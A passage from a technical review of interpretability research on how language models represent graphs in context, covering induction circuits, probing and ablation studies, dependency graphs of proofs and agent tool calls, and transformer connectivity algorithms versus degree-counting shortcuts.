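Arditi (2026) proposes such a process in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. An induction circuit consists of the induction heads described earlier and the previous-token heads they depend on. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the position after it. If "bird" once followed "apple", the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple". In a random walk, every word that followed "apple" is one of its neighbours, so the prediction is always valid.

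The previous-token heads could also produce the layout. They add information about the preceding word to each hidden state, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's vector becomes roughly its own vector plus the average of its neighbours' vectors:

```
new e_i = e_i + average of e_j over all neighbours j of i
```

Take the line 1–2–3–4 and give the nodes unrelated vectors of length one, all at right angles. One round of mixing changes the squared distances as follows:

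| Pairs | Steps apart | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 and 3–4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 2–3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1–3 and 2–4 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 1–4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The distances now follow the order of the line. The normalised energy falls from 0.50 to 0.18, close to this graph's minimum of 0.146, although no step searched for a low-energy arrangement. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors of 4,096 dimensions on the 4×4 grid, and one round of mixing made the grid visible in the first two principal components. Individual hidden states in Llama also fitted the idea of mixing. When "math" came after "plane", its hidden state tended to lie between the averages for the two words.

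To test whether the model relies on this circuit, Arditi switched off attention heads by setting their output to zero. He had ranked all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by how strongly they showed each attention pattern on repeated random text. The accuracies on the grid task are approximate:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | 0.60 |
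| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | just under 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 |

Without the top 32 induction heads, the grid was still visible in the hidden states but accuracy fell, so a good layout is not enough for good predictions. Without the top 32 previous-token heads, both the grid and the accuracy broke down. That result can't show whether the layout helps prediction, because these heads also supply the information that the induction heads need.

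The mixing model doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only after many tokens, even though previous-token heads work from the start of a prompt. Park and colleagues always averaged over the last 50 tokens, so longer prompts did not give them more neighbours to average. Arditi acknowledges this problem, and also that real heads transform the vectors they copy and act across many layers.

### Moving and removing the layout

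Park and colleagues had run a small causal test of their own. They took the hidden state of the last word in the prompt and replaced its coordinates on the first two or three principal components with those of another word. The table shows how often the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word:

| Graph | No change | Random vector | Two components | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
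| Ring | 20% | 17% | 61% | 77% |
| Grid | 17% | 16% | 57% | 68% |
| Hexagonal lattice | 7% | 6% | 30% | 42% |

The components affect the output. Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, reached a similar conclusion by removing a three-dimensional subspace that contained the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 89.7%. With 32 of the model's main copying heads switched off, accuracy was 28%, and removing the grid subspace as well lowered it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected by chance. Ransome concludes that the layout is part of how the copying heads help the model to predict.

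The coordinates that define the layout also help to identify the words, so neither test shows that the model uses the layout as a map. A head that looks up earlier occurrences of "apple" has to distinguish "apple" from other words. Changing the coordinates to those of "sand" could make it look up "sand" instead, and deleting them could make the lookup fail. A random subspace is a weak control because it contains little of what distinguishes one word from another. A better control would remove three directions that separate the words equally well but do not arrange them in a grid.

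### Two graphs in one prompt

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, tried to separate the two accounts by mixing walks on a 4×4 grid with walks on a 16-word ring. Each 100-token stretch of the prompt came from one graph or the other. In one version both graphs used the same 16 words, so each word had one set of neighbours on the grid and another on the ring. With an equal mixture, the two graphs appeared in separate principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states at layer 26.

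Kowalyshyn and colleagues argue that copying would have produced a single blend of the two graphs, but this isn't certain. Principal components are at right angles by definition, so only the appearance of each graph in its own components needs explaining. Averaging a word with its neighbours from both graphs strengthens any pattern that changes gradually over either graph, so mixing might leave traces of both. Simulating Arditi's mixing step on the combined graph would test this.

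Their other correlational evidence is also mixed. When they fitted curves to the model's accuracy, the model needed more context for the grid than for the ring, which they attribute to a preference for simpler graphs. But a model that was copying would also learn the ring sooner, since each word has two possible successors there and up to four on the grid. With longer prompts, their version of the energy measure rose slightly, from 0.785 to 0.828, when it should have fallen, though the change is well within the uncertainty of 0.076.

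The researchers then patched hidden states between 200 pairs of prompts. Each pair had one prompt from each graph, and both prompts ended on the same word. They measured the average score of that word's neighbours in the source prompt's graph minus the average score of its neighbours in the other graph. A patch at the last position closed 60% of the gap between the two runs at layer 16, 86% at layer 26 and 99% at layer 30. The 99% result is weak evidence about the mechanism, because so near the end of a 32-layer model the hidden state largely determines the next word.

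A more specific test measured the difference only on neighbours whose edges had never appeared in the prompt that received the patch. The difference was −2.8 after a patch at layer 16, 0.5 at layer 26 and 2.0 at layer 30. Kowalyshyn and colleagues take this as evidence against simple replay of observed transitions. However, the patched hidden state came from a 1,400-token walk on the graph that contains those edges. Ordinary copying could have retrieved the neighbours in that run, and the patch would then have carried them over.

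The steering test is harder to explain this way. The researchers subtracted the average hidden state at the end of ring prompts from the average at the end of grid prompts, using 1,000 of each. Adding five times this difference vector to new ring prompts closed 45% of the gap, compared with 2% for random vectors of the same length and about zero for a vector computed from shuffled graph labels. The difference vector averages over many prompts, so it can't contain the particular pairs from any one of them.

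The vector may still contain something simpler than a map. For example, it could signal that each word has many possible successors. That would spread the model's predictions and weaken its preference for the two ring neighbours, which would close part of the gap. The vector also had much less effect on the scores of neighbours whose edges were missing from the prompt.

Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that induction circuits recall observed pairs while, in parallel, another representation tracks the structure of the graph. The evidence for the induction circuits is strong. The steering result supports a general signal about which graph the walk comes from, but does not yet show that this signal specifies edges the model has never seen. A more decisive experiment would leave one edge of the grid out of every prompt and check whether the model still gives that edge a higher probability than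 a pair of words far apart on the grid.

### Representations that exist but do nothing

Next-word prediction is a poor test of whether a model has a usable map, because the model can solve it by copying. Lepori and colleagues therefore asked whether models can use the map for anything else. They call a representation *deployable* in a context if it causally affects the model's response there, and *inert* if it is decodable but has no such effect. A representation is *flexibly* deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it.

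Their first experiment used Google's instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and OLMo 2 13B from the Allen Institute for AI. The graphs were grids and lines of 16 or 25 words. In one condition, the walk was already part of the model's reply, and the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to name a valid next word in its reply, after several formatting tokens and an answer marker.

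The models predicted reliably in the first condition and poorly in the second. The layouts were about equally good in both, and if anything slightly better when the prediction came later. Extending the prompts to 1,500 tokens or pairs did not help.

Copying is a natural explanation. When the model continues the walk directly, the last token is the current word, so an induction head can look up what followed that word earlier. When the answer comes later, the last token is a marker, and the model must first recover the word that ended the walk. Like Arditi's ablation of induction heads, the experiment therefore shows that a good layout does not guarantee a good prediction, but it does not show why the prediction fails.

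### Adaptive world modeling

The second experiment needs more than observed pairs. In adaptive world modeling, the prompt contains a walk followed by examples of a rule that maps each word to the word in a certain relative position, such as two cells below it. The model then has to apply the rule to a new word. Suppose one column of the grid reads

```
lamp
river
coat
spoon
```

The rule maps "lamp" to "coat" and "river" to "spoon". These pairs never appear next to each other in the walk, so the model must combine two steps in the right direction.

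All four open models did poorly. Their best results were about 40%, on the 4×4 grid with rules of one or two steps. For the one-step rule, ignoring the rule and picking a random neighbour from the walk gives 33.3%, which is only slightly lower.

The two-step rule has a similar loophole. Only eight pairs on a 4×4 grid fit the rule, and they use each of the 16 words exactly once. Six examples and the question contain 13 of those words, so a model that avoids repeating them has three left to choose from and a one in three chance of answering correctly without using the layout.

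Some models could learn the rules when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, scoring above 75% on the 4×4 grid. Lepori and colleagues also found that the hidden states of the same words reflected the grid less well in the rule examples than in the walk. They interpret this as the models failing to carry the layout over to the new task. Previous-token mixing would have much the same effect, because adjacent words in each example of the two-step rule are not neighbours on the grid.

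The researchers then tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, four reasoning models from 2025 that write out long reasoning before they answer. Some did fairly well with one- and two-step rules on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the prompt stated the coordinates, both Gemini models were almost perfect.

The difficulty thus seems to lie in working out the grid from the walk and using it. When Lepori and colleagues asked the Gemini models to describe the structure behind a walk, the models often mentioned a grid of the right size, but such answers counted as correct even if they placed the words wrongly. Telling the models the size of the grid, and that the rule mapped positions to positions, improved their scores but did not make them perfect. Written reasoning did not always help. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did much better without it, whereas Pro got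 worse when its reasoning was limited to 128 tokens.

### Demonstrations with new words

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave models complete demonstrations of the two-step task before the question. Each demonstration contained a walk through nodes named after fruits, and examples of the rule. The fruits had new positions every time, so a model could not reuse an answer from an earlier grid. They tested three Qwen3 base models from Alibaba, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on five graphs: three rectangular grids, a triangular grid, and a torus, which is a grid whose opposite edges are joined.

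Accuracy improved on every graph as the number of demonstrations rose from 0 to 32. It also improved when the demonstrations used different types of graph from the one in the question. Demonstrations that left out the walks or the rule examples, or gave random answers, helped much less.

To find out whether the models were building better layouts, Matsutani and colleagues trained an adjacency probe on the hidden states of the words in the final walk. It converts the squared distance d(u,v) of a structural probe into a probability:

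```
p(u and v adjacent) = σ(β − d(u,v))
```

The probe's matrix reduces each hidden state to two numbers, or four for the torus, and β sets how close two words must be to count as neighbours. For the 4-billion-parameter model on the 4×4 grid, the AUROC at layer 20 was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16, compared with about 0.5 for random vectors. Demonstrations therefore didn't make the layout easier to decode, but the random baseline doesn't rule out that the probe detects which words appeared next to each other in the walk instead of the layout.

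What changed was the part of the hidden state that contained the layout. The researchers compared the two-dimensional subspaces found by probes trained with different numbers of demonstrations. An overlap of 1 means that two subspaces are identical, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The averages below are for the same model and grid:

| Layer | 0 vs 16 demonstrations | 16 vs 32 demonstrations |
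|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.34 | 0.83 |
| 36 | 0.19 | 0.88 |

The high overlap between 16 and 32 demonstrations suggests that probes find much the same subspace when conditions are similar, so the low figures in the middle column are unlikely to be training noise. But the move was only partial, because at layer 36 the probe trained without demonstrations still scored 0.66 on hidden states from prompts with 16 demonstrations, compared with 0.74 for a probe trained on those prompts.

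The average hidden state also shifted almost perpendicular to the layout's subspace. This is weaker evidence, because a random vector in 2,560 dimensions typically makes an angle of about 88 degrees with any given plane.

### Did the demonstrations bring the layout into use?

Matsutani and colleagues tested use with 20 rounds of the iterative removal described earlier, applied at every layer. As a control, they removed random subspaces of the same dimension, scaled so that each word's vector changed by the same amount. The table shows how much each removal lowered the log probability of the correct answer, averaged over the five graphs:

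| Model | Graph removed, 0 demos | Random removed, 0 demos | Graph removed, 16 demos | Random removed, 16 demos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.134 | 0.269 | 0.125 | 0.092 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.143 | 0.061 | 0.044 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.012 | 0.116 | 0.062 | 0.050 |

Removing the directions that encode the graph did less harm than removing random directions when there were no demonstrations, but more harm when there were 16. The difference shifted this way for all 15 combinations of model and graph, and the shift was statistically significant for 12. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that demonstrations lead the models to use the layout more, though still only partially.

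Much of the change comes from the control, in which random directions are removed instead of the graph. Removing random directions became less harmful in all 15 combinations, while removing the graph became more harmful in only eight. Demonstrations might just make the models less sensitive to disturbances in general. With 16 demonstrations, removing the graph lowered the probability of the correct answer by only about 1 to 3% more than removing random directions.

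But the test may underestimate how much the models use the layout, because much of it survived. For the 4-billion-parameter model on the 4×4 grid, a new probe still reached an AUROC of about 0.68 at layer 20 after 20 rounds.

The gain in accuracy also calls for caution because the models may have reached some answers by elimination. The Qwen3 models did almost as well when the researchers shuffled the words in the final walk, which destroys the information about neighbours. The demonstrations had apparently taught them to choose a word that was missing from the rule examples. Elimination was not the whole explanation, however, because when the models chose one of the three remaining candidates on the 4×4 grid, they were correct more often than the one time in three expected from guessing.

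Larger commercial models gained more from the walk itself. With reasoning switched off and 32 demonstrations, GPT-6.1-Terra scored above 80% on some graphs, and shuffling the walk clearly reduced its accuracy. This is the best behavioural evidence that a language model can infer a graph from a walk and apply a new rule to it without writing out its reasoning.

### Conflict or different conditions

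The findings on inert layouts and those on demonstrations differ mostly in their conditions. Without demonstrations, the Qwen3 models also had decodable layouts and did poorly on the two-step task. Lepori and colleagues tried a prompt with three worked examples, which failed, but all three examples used the same grid with the same words in the same places. Matsutani and colleagues included as many as 32 demonstrations and moved the words each time, so the prompt repeatedly showed that the answer depended on the latest walk. The studies also used different models and prompt lengths. Matsutani and colleagues used walks of only 48 to 80 words, while the other studies' prompts were mostly several hundred to 1,500 tokens long. Nobody has yet tested the varied demonstrations on the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models that failed.

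"Inert" therefore describes a representation in a particular prompt, not a permanent limit of the model. It is less clear whether demonstrations let the model use the layout. In open models, whose hidden states researchers can examine, elimination accounts for much of the gain, and removing the layout has a small effect. The gain that depends most clearly on the walk came from commercial models, whose hidden states outside researchers can't probe.

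## Dependency graphs of proofs and tool calls in language models

Proofs and sequences of tool calls have dependency graphs that the prompt never presents as a list of edges or as a walk. In a proof, each conclusion depends on the statements it follows from. When an AI agent calls software tools, one call often needs a value that an earlier call returned. Two studies from 2026 decoded such graphs from the hidden states of pretrained language models, but simpler cues in the text could explain part of both results.

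### How a proof becomes a graph

ProofWriter is a collection of logic problems in plain English, each with facts, rules, a query to judge true or false, and a proof. Zhong and colleagues turned each proof into a directed acyclic graph (DAG). Its nodes are the facts the proof uses, the intermediate conclusions and the final answer. Each time the proof applies a rule, an edge runs from each premise to the conclusion.

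One problem asks whether Fiona is nice. It states that Fiona is cold, and the proof applies five rules:

```
cold            → green
green           → young
green and young → smart
smart           → red
green and red   → nice
```

The graph has six nodes ("Fiona is cold", "Fiona is green" and so on) and seven edges, because two of the rules have two premises.

A node's depth depends on its longest path to the final answer, which reflects the remaining work better than the shortest path does. For example, "green" has a direct edge to "nice", but the last rule also needs "red", which takes three more steps to derive from "green". Counting from the first statement, the depths are 0 for "cold", 1 for "green", 2 for "young", 3 for "smart", 4 for "red" and 5 for "nice". The distance between two nodes is also the length of the longest path between them, and pairs with no path in either direction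 have no distance.

### Depth, distance and adjacency

Zhong and colleagues put each statement separately after the same facts and rules, so the probes couldn't use the distance between statements in the text to tell which were adjacent in the dependency graph. The input did not include the query.

In Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, the probe scores for depth, distance and adjacency all rose through the early layers, peaked near layer 25 and then declined slightly. Models from other families showed a similar pattern. The researchers combined the three probes to rebuild whole graphs. In one example, the graph rebuilt from layer 8 had four of the six true edges among many false ones. The graph from layer 22 had five true edges and few false ones, but by layer 28 the longest edge was missing.

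The adjacency score is hard to interpret because depth alone nearly determines which nodes are adjacent. In the test set, the share of pairs with an edge was:

| Difference in depth | Pairs | With an edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,026 | 90.0% |
| 2 | 4,816 | 10.8% |
| 3 | 3,575 | 10.2% |
| 4 | 2,342 | 8.6% |
| 5 | 1,145 | 7.7% |

Two nodes at the same depth never share an edge. Predicting an edge whenever two nodes are one level apart, using only their depths, would give a precision of 0.90, recall of 0.82 and F1 of 0.86. Some information about depth is also easy to get. For example, the facts at the start of a proof appear word for word in the prompt, while the conclusions do not.

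Scoring the adjacency probe separately for each difference in depth would remove this advantage. Zhong and colleagues separated the pairs this way and found that longer edges became recoverable in later layers. But they rescaled each group's scores so that its worst layer got 0 and its best got 1. The rescaled scores show in which layers the probe comes close to its best score for long edges, but not how good that best score is. The depth probe showed a similar shift, with early statements easiest to place in earlier layers and late ones in later layers. One would expect this if the model traced a statement back through the rules one step at a time, but it doesn't prove that the model does so.

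### Could shared words reveal the edges?

The study compared its main probes with three baselines, which all scored far lower. One gave the model each statement without the facts and rules, another replaced the hidden states with word features, and the third shuffled the labels. The first two results make it unlikely that the probes could recover the graph from the words of the statements alone.

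But they do not exclude the words of the rules. "Green people are young" contains the distinctive words of both statements it connects. One could therefore predict an edge whenever some rule in the prompt has one statement's adjective among its premises and the other's in its conclusion, ignoring direction as the adjacency probe does. The Fiona problem has nine rules, including some that the proof doesn't use. Without any reasoning about Fiona, this method finds all seven edges and adds only two false ones, "smart"–"cold" and "nice"–"smart", which gives an F1 of 0.88.

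None of the three baselines could find these matches. The statement-only baseline has no rules to match. Even if the word features covered the whole prompt, the rules would add the same amount to every statement's vector, and subtracting one vector from another in the probe would cancel it. The shuffled-label baseline can't use the matches because shuffling the labels makes every cue useless.

The baselines therefore show that the surrounding text matters, but not that the model infers anything from it. Attention could look up "green" in the rules and copy "young" into the vector for "Fiona is green", much as copying between neighbours can produce a grid in the random-walk experiments. A better test would use the word-matching method as a baseline and check whether the probe scores real proof steps higher than pairs such as "smart" and "cold", which share a rule but not a proof step.

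The probes scored even higher on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, where GPT-5 mini had extracted the graphs from worked solutions. The statement-only and word-feature baselines also scored slightly higher there. One edge in these graphs runs from "Ernesto is 11 years old now" to "In 3 years, Ernesto will be 14 years old", and the shared name is an obvious clue that the two statements are connected.

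In *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs*, Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues (2026) addressed a different confound, the closeness of related names in the text. They described family trees, metro maps and other structures to language models, with the relations in random order. Related names still tended to be close together, so the researchers listed all the names again in a fixed order and probed the hidden states there. In the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the rank correlation between decoded and true distances was about 0.80, compared with about zero in an untrained model. Closeness in the text can't explain this result, but the appearance of related names in the same sentence still might, because the prompt stated every relation directly, as in "James is the dad of Joseph".

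### Model size and correct answers

Zhong and colleagues' probe scores rose with model size up to about 8 billion parameters, then began to level off. Instruction tuning and reasoning training made much less difference. The rise with size could come from the probe itself, because larger models have wider hidden states, which give a probe with one weight per dimension more weights. Diego-Simón and colleagues limited their probe's output to 128 dimensions in models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Scores still rose with model size, while untrained models of every size stayed near chance. Wider hidden states alone therefore don't seem to explain the improvement, at least for their graphs.

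Zhong and colleagues also found slightly higher probe scores on problems that the model answered correctly, but the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. They then rebuilt graphs at intervals while 4-billion-parameter models wrote out solutions to logic, arithmetic and programming problems. Graph quality tended to rise before accuracy did, and both measures ranked the model variants in the same order. This could happen even if the hidden states contained nothing beyond the text, because the text that a model writes comes to contain the steps of the proof and, soon afterwards, the answer.

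An earlier study found a closer link with accuracy. In *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2023) used attention weights instead of hidden states to recover ProofWriter proofs with at most one level of inference. Across many random samples of problems, LLaMA-7B's accuracy had a correlation of 0.71 with how well the probe could identify each useful statement's level in the proof from the model's attention. Difficulty may explain part of this correlation, because adding irrelevant statements lowered both measures. Accuracy fell from 95% with 4 statements to 86% with 24, and the probe's score fell from 93 to 80 out of 100.

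### Steering towards the correct graph

To test whether the graph affects the answer, Zhong and colleagues changed the hidden states of Qwen3-4B while it was solving problems:

1. Pause the model after a set number of tokens and find the latest mention of each proof statement in the text it has written.
2. At layer 21, compute the direction of change at those mentions that most reduces the error of the three probes, measured against the correct graph.
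3. Scale the change to a fixed fraction of the size of the hidden states, add it and recompute everything that depends on it.
4. Let the model continue writing.

Of 363 runs that had failed, 47 (13%) had correct continuations without steering and as many as 73 (20%) did with it. Runs that were already correct barely changed. If the two counts came from independent samples, the gain would be about 2.6 standard errors, more than chance usually produces, although 73 is the best result among several settings.

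The gain still doesn't show that the model uses the graph, because the intervention relies on the correct proof. It changes the hidden states only of statements in the proof, which marks them as relevant, and it changes each one according to its place in the graph. The depth probe is a weighted sum, w · z, so reducing its error moves the states of deeper statements along w and those of shallower ones the opposite way. Deeper statements usually come later in a written solution, so w may partly encode how far the solution has progressed. Moving states along w could therefore help a model produce a final answer even if it doesn't represent the edges.

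The obvious control is to steer towards a wrong graph, with the same statements and a change of the same size. If the model uses the edges, the gain should disappear and new errors should match the wrong graph. If the gain remains, the correct edges did not cause it. Zhong and colleagues report neither this control nor one with random directions.

Without such controls, the improvement could come from simply disturbing the model at useful positions. A failed run's score cannot fall, and on a true-or-false question, switching away from a wrong answer corrects it. The correct runs remained stable, which shows that the intervention was not broadly harmful, but a small disturbance could leave a sound solution intact and still change a shaky one.

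*Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) compares vectors computed for each language with random vectors of the same length. On a set of mathematics problems in 12 languages, the score was 65.87 with the computed vectors and 62.43 with the random ones. Only the difference of 3.4 points is evidence that the particular direction matters. Diego-Simón and colleagues instead pushed the correct answer's hidden state both along and against a relation's direction. The two pushes have the same length, so a difference between their effects must come from the direction.

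### Dependencies between tool calls

*Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (Sun and Kazakov, 2026) studies Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent in a simulated shop. The agent might call one tool to find a customer's ID and another to look up that customer's orders. An edge joins the first call to the second if at least four consecutive characters of the first call's output reappear in the second call's input. The 105 runs gave 1,129 pairs of calls, of which 286 had an edge. Another 103 pairs were purely transitive, meaning the first call was connected to the second only through other calls.

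The probe was a logistic regression on two vectors, one from the end of each call. The table compares its AUROC on new runs with predictions from simpler information:

| Information | Direct edges | Purely transitive pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.869 | 0.986 |
| Order and distance of the calls | 0.792 | 0.823 |
| Tool names, order and distance | 0.823 | – |
| Word overlap, tool names and order | 0.830 | – |

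For direct edges, the hidden states add only about 0.04 to the last two baselines. A baseline with the full text could do much better than any of these, because the labels come from text matching. Under a stricter definition, which counts only identifiers passed between matching fields, the AUROC for direct edges rises to 0.947 and the advantage over order and distance grows to 0.289. But in this comparison the paper counts 414 edges under the original definition instead of 286, for the same number of pairs, so the two results may not be directly comparable.

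Swapping the two vectors lowered the score for direct edges from 0.869 to 0.724, so the probe treats the source and the target differently. But every edge and every training pair runs from an earlier call to a later one. A probe that could only distinguish early calls from late ones would also do worse after the swap, so the drop doesn't show that the model encodes the direction of a dependency separately from the order of the calls.

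### Why distant calls are easier to link

The score also rose with the number of edges between two calls, from 0.869 for one edge to 0.974 for two and 0.995 for three or more. Sun and Kazakov suggest that distant dependencies may reflect the overall plan of a run, but acknowledge that the negative examples were easier in the transitive task.

Two calls linked only through other calls must be at least two calls apart, so distance in the transcript is an obvious clue. The paper's controls show that distance explains only part of the difference between the direct and transitive tasks. The score from order and distance is 0.031 higher on the transitive task, while the probe's score is 0.117 higher.

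Tool names could explain more of the probe results, because they may also help predict transitive pairs. A typical run finds the customer, looks up an order and then changes or cancels it, so a customer search and a later cancellation are likely to be a transitive pair whatever the details of the run. The baselines with tool names cover only direct edges, so they do not rule out this explanation.

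The probe's form also favours such general patterns. A linear probe on two joined vectors only adds a score for the source to a score for the target, so it cannot match particular sources with particular targets, as with the five-node graph earlier. If the agent looks up orders A and B and then cancels both, the probe can represent that lookups tend to supply values and cancellations tend to receive them, but not which lookup supplied which cancellation. This limitation matters less for transitive pairs, because an early lookup often contributes to many later calls. A probe with hidden layers could match the calls, but it scored only 0.866, perhaps because 1,129 pairs were too few to learn from.

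In another test, Sun and Kazakov replayed recorded runs after replacing one value in a tool's output with another of the same type. The decoded graph hardly changed, but it changed considerably when they emptied the output. They conclude that the probe tracks the structure of the run rather than particular values. But if the later calls in the replay kept the old value, the replacement removed the reuse that defines an edge, and a probe that detected actual reuse should have responded.

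Results on other benchmarks depended on how predictable the order of calls was:

| Benchmark | Direct edges | Transitive pairs | Transitive pairs, order and distance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHop | 0.854 | 0.966 | 0.805 |
| ComplexFuncBench | 0.849 | 0.943 | 0.872 |
| TaskBench | 0.894 | 0.888 | 0.891 |

In TaskBench, the model writes its whole plan at once and the benchmark supplies the graph. Adding hidden states to order and distance did not improve the probe's predictions, and distant pairs were no easier to predict than direct ones.

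There is also no evidence that the agent uses the decoded graph. In 80 pairs of runs that began with the same tools but differed in one edge, Sun and Kazakov patched the earlier call's hidden state from one run into the other. At layer 57, the patch slightly shifted what the probe decoded at a later call, in the expected direction for 87.5% of the pairs. At layer 41, the average shift was in the opposite direction. The patch never changed the agent's next tool call, and the same was true for Llama-3.3-70B.

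### What reachability means in these graphs

In path-finding, reachability helps the model avoid dead ends when it chooses its next step. The proof graphs of Zhong and colleagues have no dead ends, since they include only statements that contribute to the final answer. Every node reaches the target, so a probe has no unreachable nodes to distinguish from reachable ones. Their distance probe also uses only pairs that have a path between them, so it doesn't test whether the model distinguishes reachable pairs from unreachable ones.

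A single path is enough to reach the target in a path-finding graph, but it may not be enough to prove a conclusion in a proof graph, where a rule can also require other facts. In the Fiona graph, "red" reaches "nice", but "red" alone doesn't prove that Fiona is nice because the rule also requires "green".

For tool calls, reachability shows where information came from. By the time the probe reads the hidden state of the later call, the agent has already made every call on the path from the earlier one. The agent needs the right value for its next call, but it doesn't need to know which earlier calls that value ultimately depends on. The graph includes a dependency only if the later call reuses a value, so it leaves out cases where the agent makes a call only because an earlier search found nothing.

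Reachability must also be transitive, so if call 1 reaches call 2 and call 2 reaches call 3, then call 1 reaches call 3. Sun and Kazakov tested their predicted direct edges for this property. When the probe predicted the first two edges, it predicted the third 30.7% of the time, below the 42.9% expected if its predictions were independent. This result is weak evidence about reachability, because direct edges don't have to be transitive. The test would be informative if it combined the direct predictions with those of the transitive probe, whose AUROC of 0.986 measures only how well it ranks separate pairs.

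## Telling a graph algorithm from a shortcut

A graph algorithm derives reachability from the edges, so it also works on kinds of graph that were not used in training. A shortcut relies on a property that usually correlates with reachability in the training graphs, and it fails on graphs where that correlation doesn't hold. An algorithm can also fail because a model has a limited number of layers, but its failures should begin at a limit that follows from how the algorithm works, such as a certain path length.

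### A ring and two triangles

Take six nodes and join them in two different ways, with edges that can be travelled in both directions:

```
ring:            1–2–3–4–5–6–1
two triangles:   1–2–3–1     4–5–6–4
```

Both graphs have six edges, and every node has two neighbours. But nodes 1 and 4, which are opposite each other in the ring, have a path between them only in the ring. A rule that uses only the degrees of the two nodes (the number of edges at each) must give the same answer in both graphs, so it is wrong in one. Counting each neighbour's neighbours doesn't help, because every node has two.

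Node degree can predict connectivity very well on random graphs. Among graphs with 20 nodes and a 20% chance of an edge between each pair, about a quarter are disconnected, nearly always because some node has no edges. A probe that labels two nodes "connected" whenever both have at least one neighbour would get every pair right in more than 98% of all such graphs. It would also do well on unseen random graphs and far outperform a probe trained on shuffled labels. Its score would therefore look like strong evidence that the model encodes connectivity, even if the hidden states contained only degrees.

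### How far a given number of layers can reach

Ye and colleagues studied when transformers learn to count degrees instead of following edges. Their models read the adjacency matrix directly, with one row per node, and output a score for every pair. The theory uses a simplified "disentangled" transformer, which has no feed-forward part and places each layer's output beside the earlier coordinates instead of adding it to them. With n nodes, each layer computes

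```
attention(h) = max(0, h W hᵀ) h / n
```

h starts as the identity matrix I and the matrix A side by side. In this section A has ones on its diagonal, as if every node had an edge to itself. If W is the identity, then h hᵀ is I + A². Multiplying this by h gives I + A² and A + A³, so one layer covers paths of up to three edges. Each layer triples the distance because the formula contains h three times, so after L layers the model covers paths of up to 3^L edges. The number of layers needed still grows with the logarithm of the distance, as with repeated squaring.

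Ye and colleagues call 3^L the model's capacity and prove that no such model with non-negative weights can solve every graph with longer distances. If the model never gives a positive score to an unconnected pair, information can't travel more than 3^L edges, so the model misses a connected pair that is 3^L + 1 edges apart. If it does give some unconnected pair a positive score, one can construct a graph that contains both this error and a path of length 3^L + 1.

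The trained models had the predicted limits, even though their weights could be negative. A two-layer model was at least 99% accurate only on pairs up to 9 edges apart, and a three-layer model only on pairs up to 27 apart. A standard two-layer transformer also had a limit of 9 edges.

### An algorithmic part and a degree-counting part

Renaming the nodes of a graph should not change which of them are connected. Ye and colleagues prove that if every layer respects this symmetry, each n-by-n block of its weight matrix must have the form

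```
aI + bJ
```

where J is a matrix of ones and a and b are numbers. The I part compares the rows of two nodes entry by entry, which combines information only where the rows overlap. Over several layers, this computes powers of A. The J part replaces each row by its sum, which for a row of A is the node's degree, and then multiplies the two sums. The scores for nodes 1 and 4 show the difference:

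| Score for nodes 1 and 4 | Ring | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Three-step walks (entry of A³) | 2 | 0 |
| Product of degrees, including the self-edge | 9 | 9 |

When the researchers trained a one-layer model on random eight-node graphs without imposing this form, its weights still came close to it. The I and J parts both grew during roughly the first 200 of 10,000 training steps. After that, the I part kept growing and the J part shrank.

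Whether the J part shrinks depends on the training graphs. The theory converts a score z into a probability of connection, 1 − e^(−αz), where α is a positive constant. The training loss for a pair is then

```
connected pair:      −log(1 − e^(−αz))
unconnected pair:     αz
```

For a connected pair beyond the model's capacity, the I part adds nothing to the score, however large its weights are. A score of zero would make the loss infinite, so training has to raise the score through the J part, which scores pairs by their degrees. For an unconnected pair, any score from the J part adds to the loss. Training therefore pushes the J part towards zero if most training graphs are within capacity, and strengthens it if many connected graphs are beyond capacity.

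### Changing the training graphs

The standard two-layer transformers from the first section, trained on random 20-node graphs, failed on two separate ten-node chains and on two separate ten-node cliques (in a clique, every node has an edge to every other). Lack of depth can't explain either failure. The ends of a ten-node chain are nine edges apart, which is exactly the capacity of two layers, and nodes in the same clique are one edge apart.

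Ye and colleagues then trained the same kind of transformer only on random graphs in which no two connected nodes were more than nine edges apart. This model generalised to the two chains and also did better on the two cliques. In a one-layer disentangled model, the equivalent restriction raised the I part's share of the squared weights to nearly 100%. A model whose training data included a small proportion of graphs beyond its capacity still solved the chains, as long as the I part's share stayed above roughly 90%.

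Training on graphs that are too easy causes a different problem. One-layer models can handle distances of up to three edges. Those trained on distances of up to two solved short chains but not longer ones, while those trained on distances of up to four struggled with both. Training on distances of up to three worked best.

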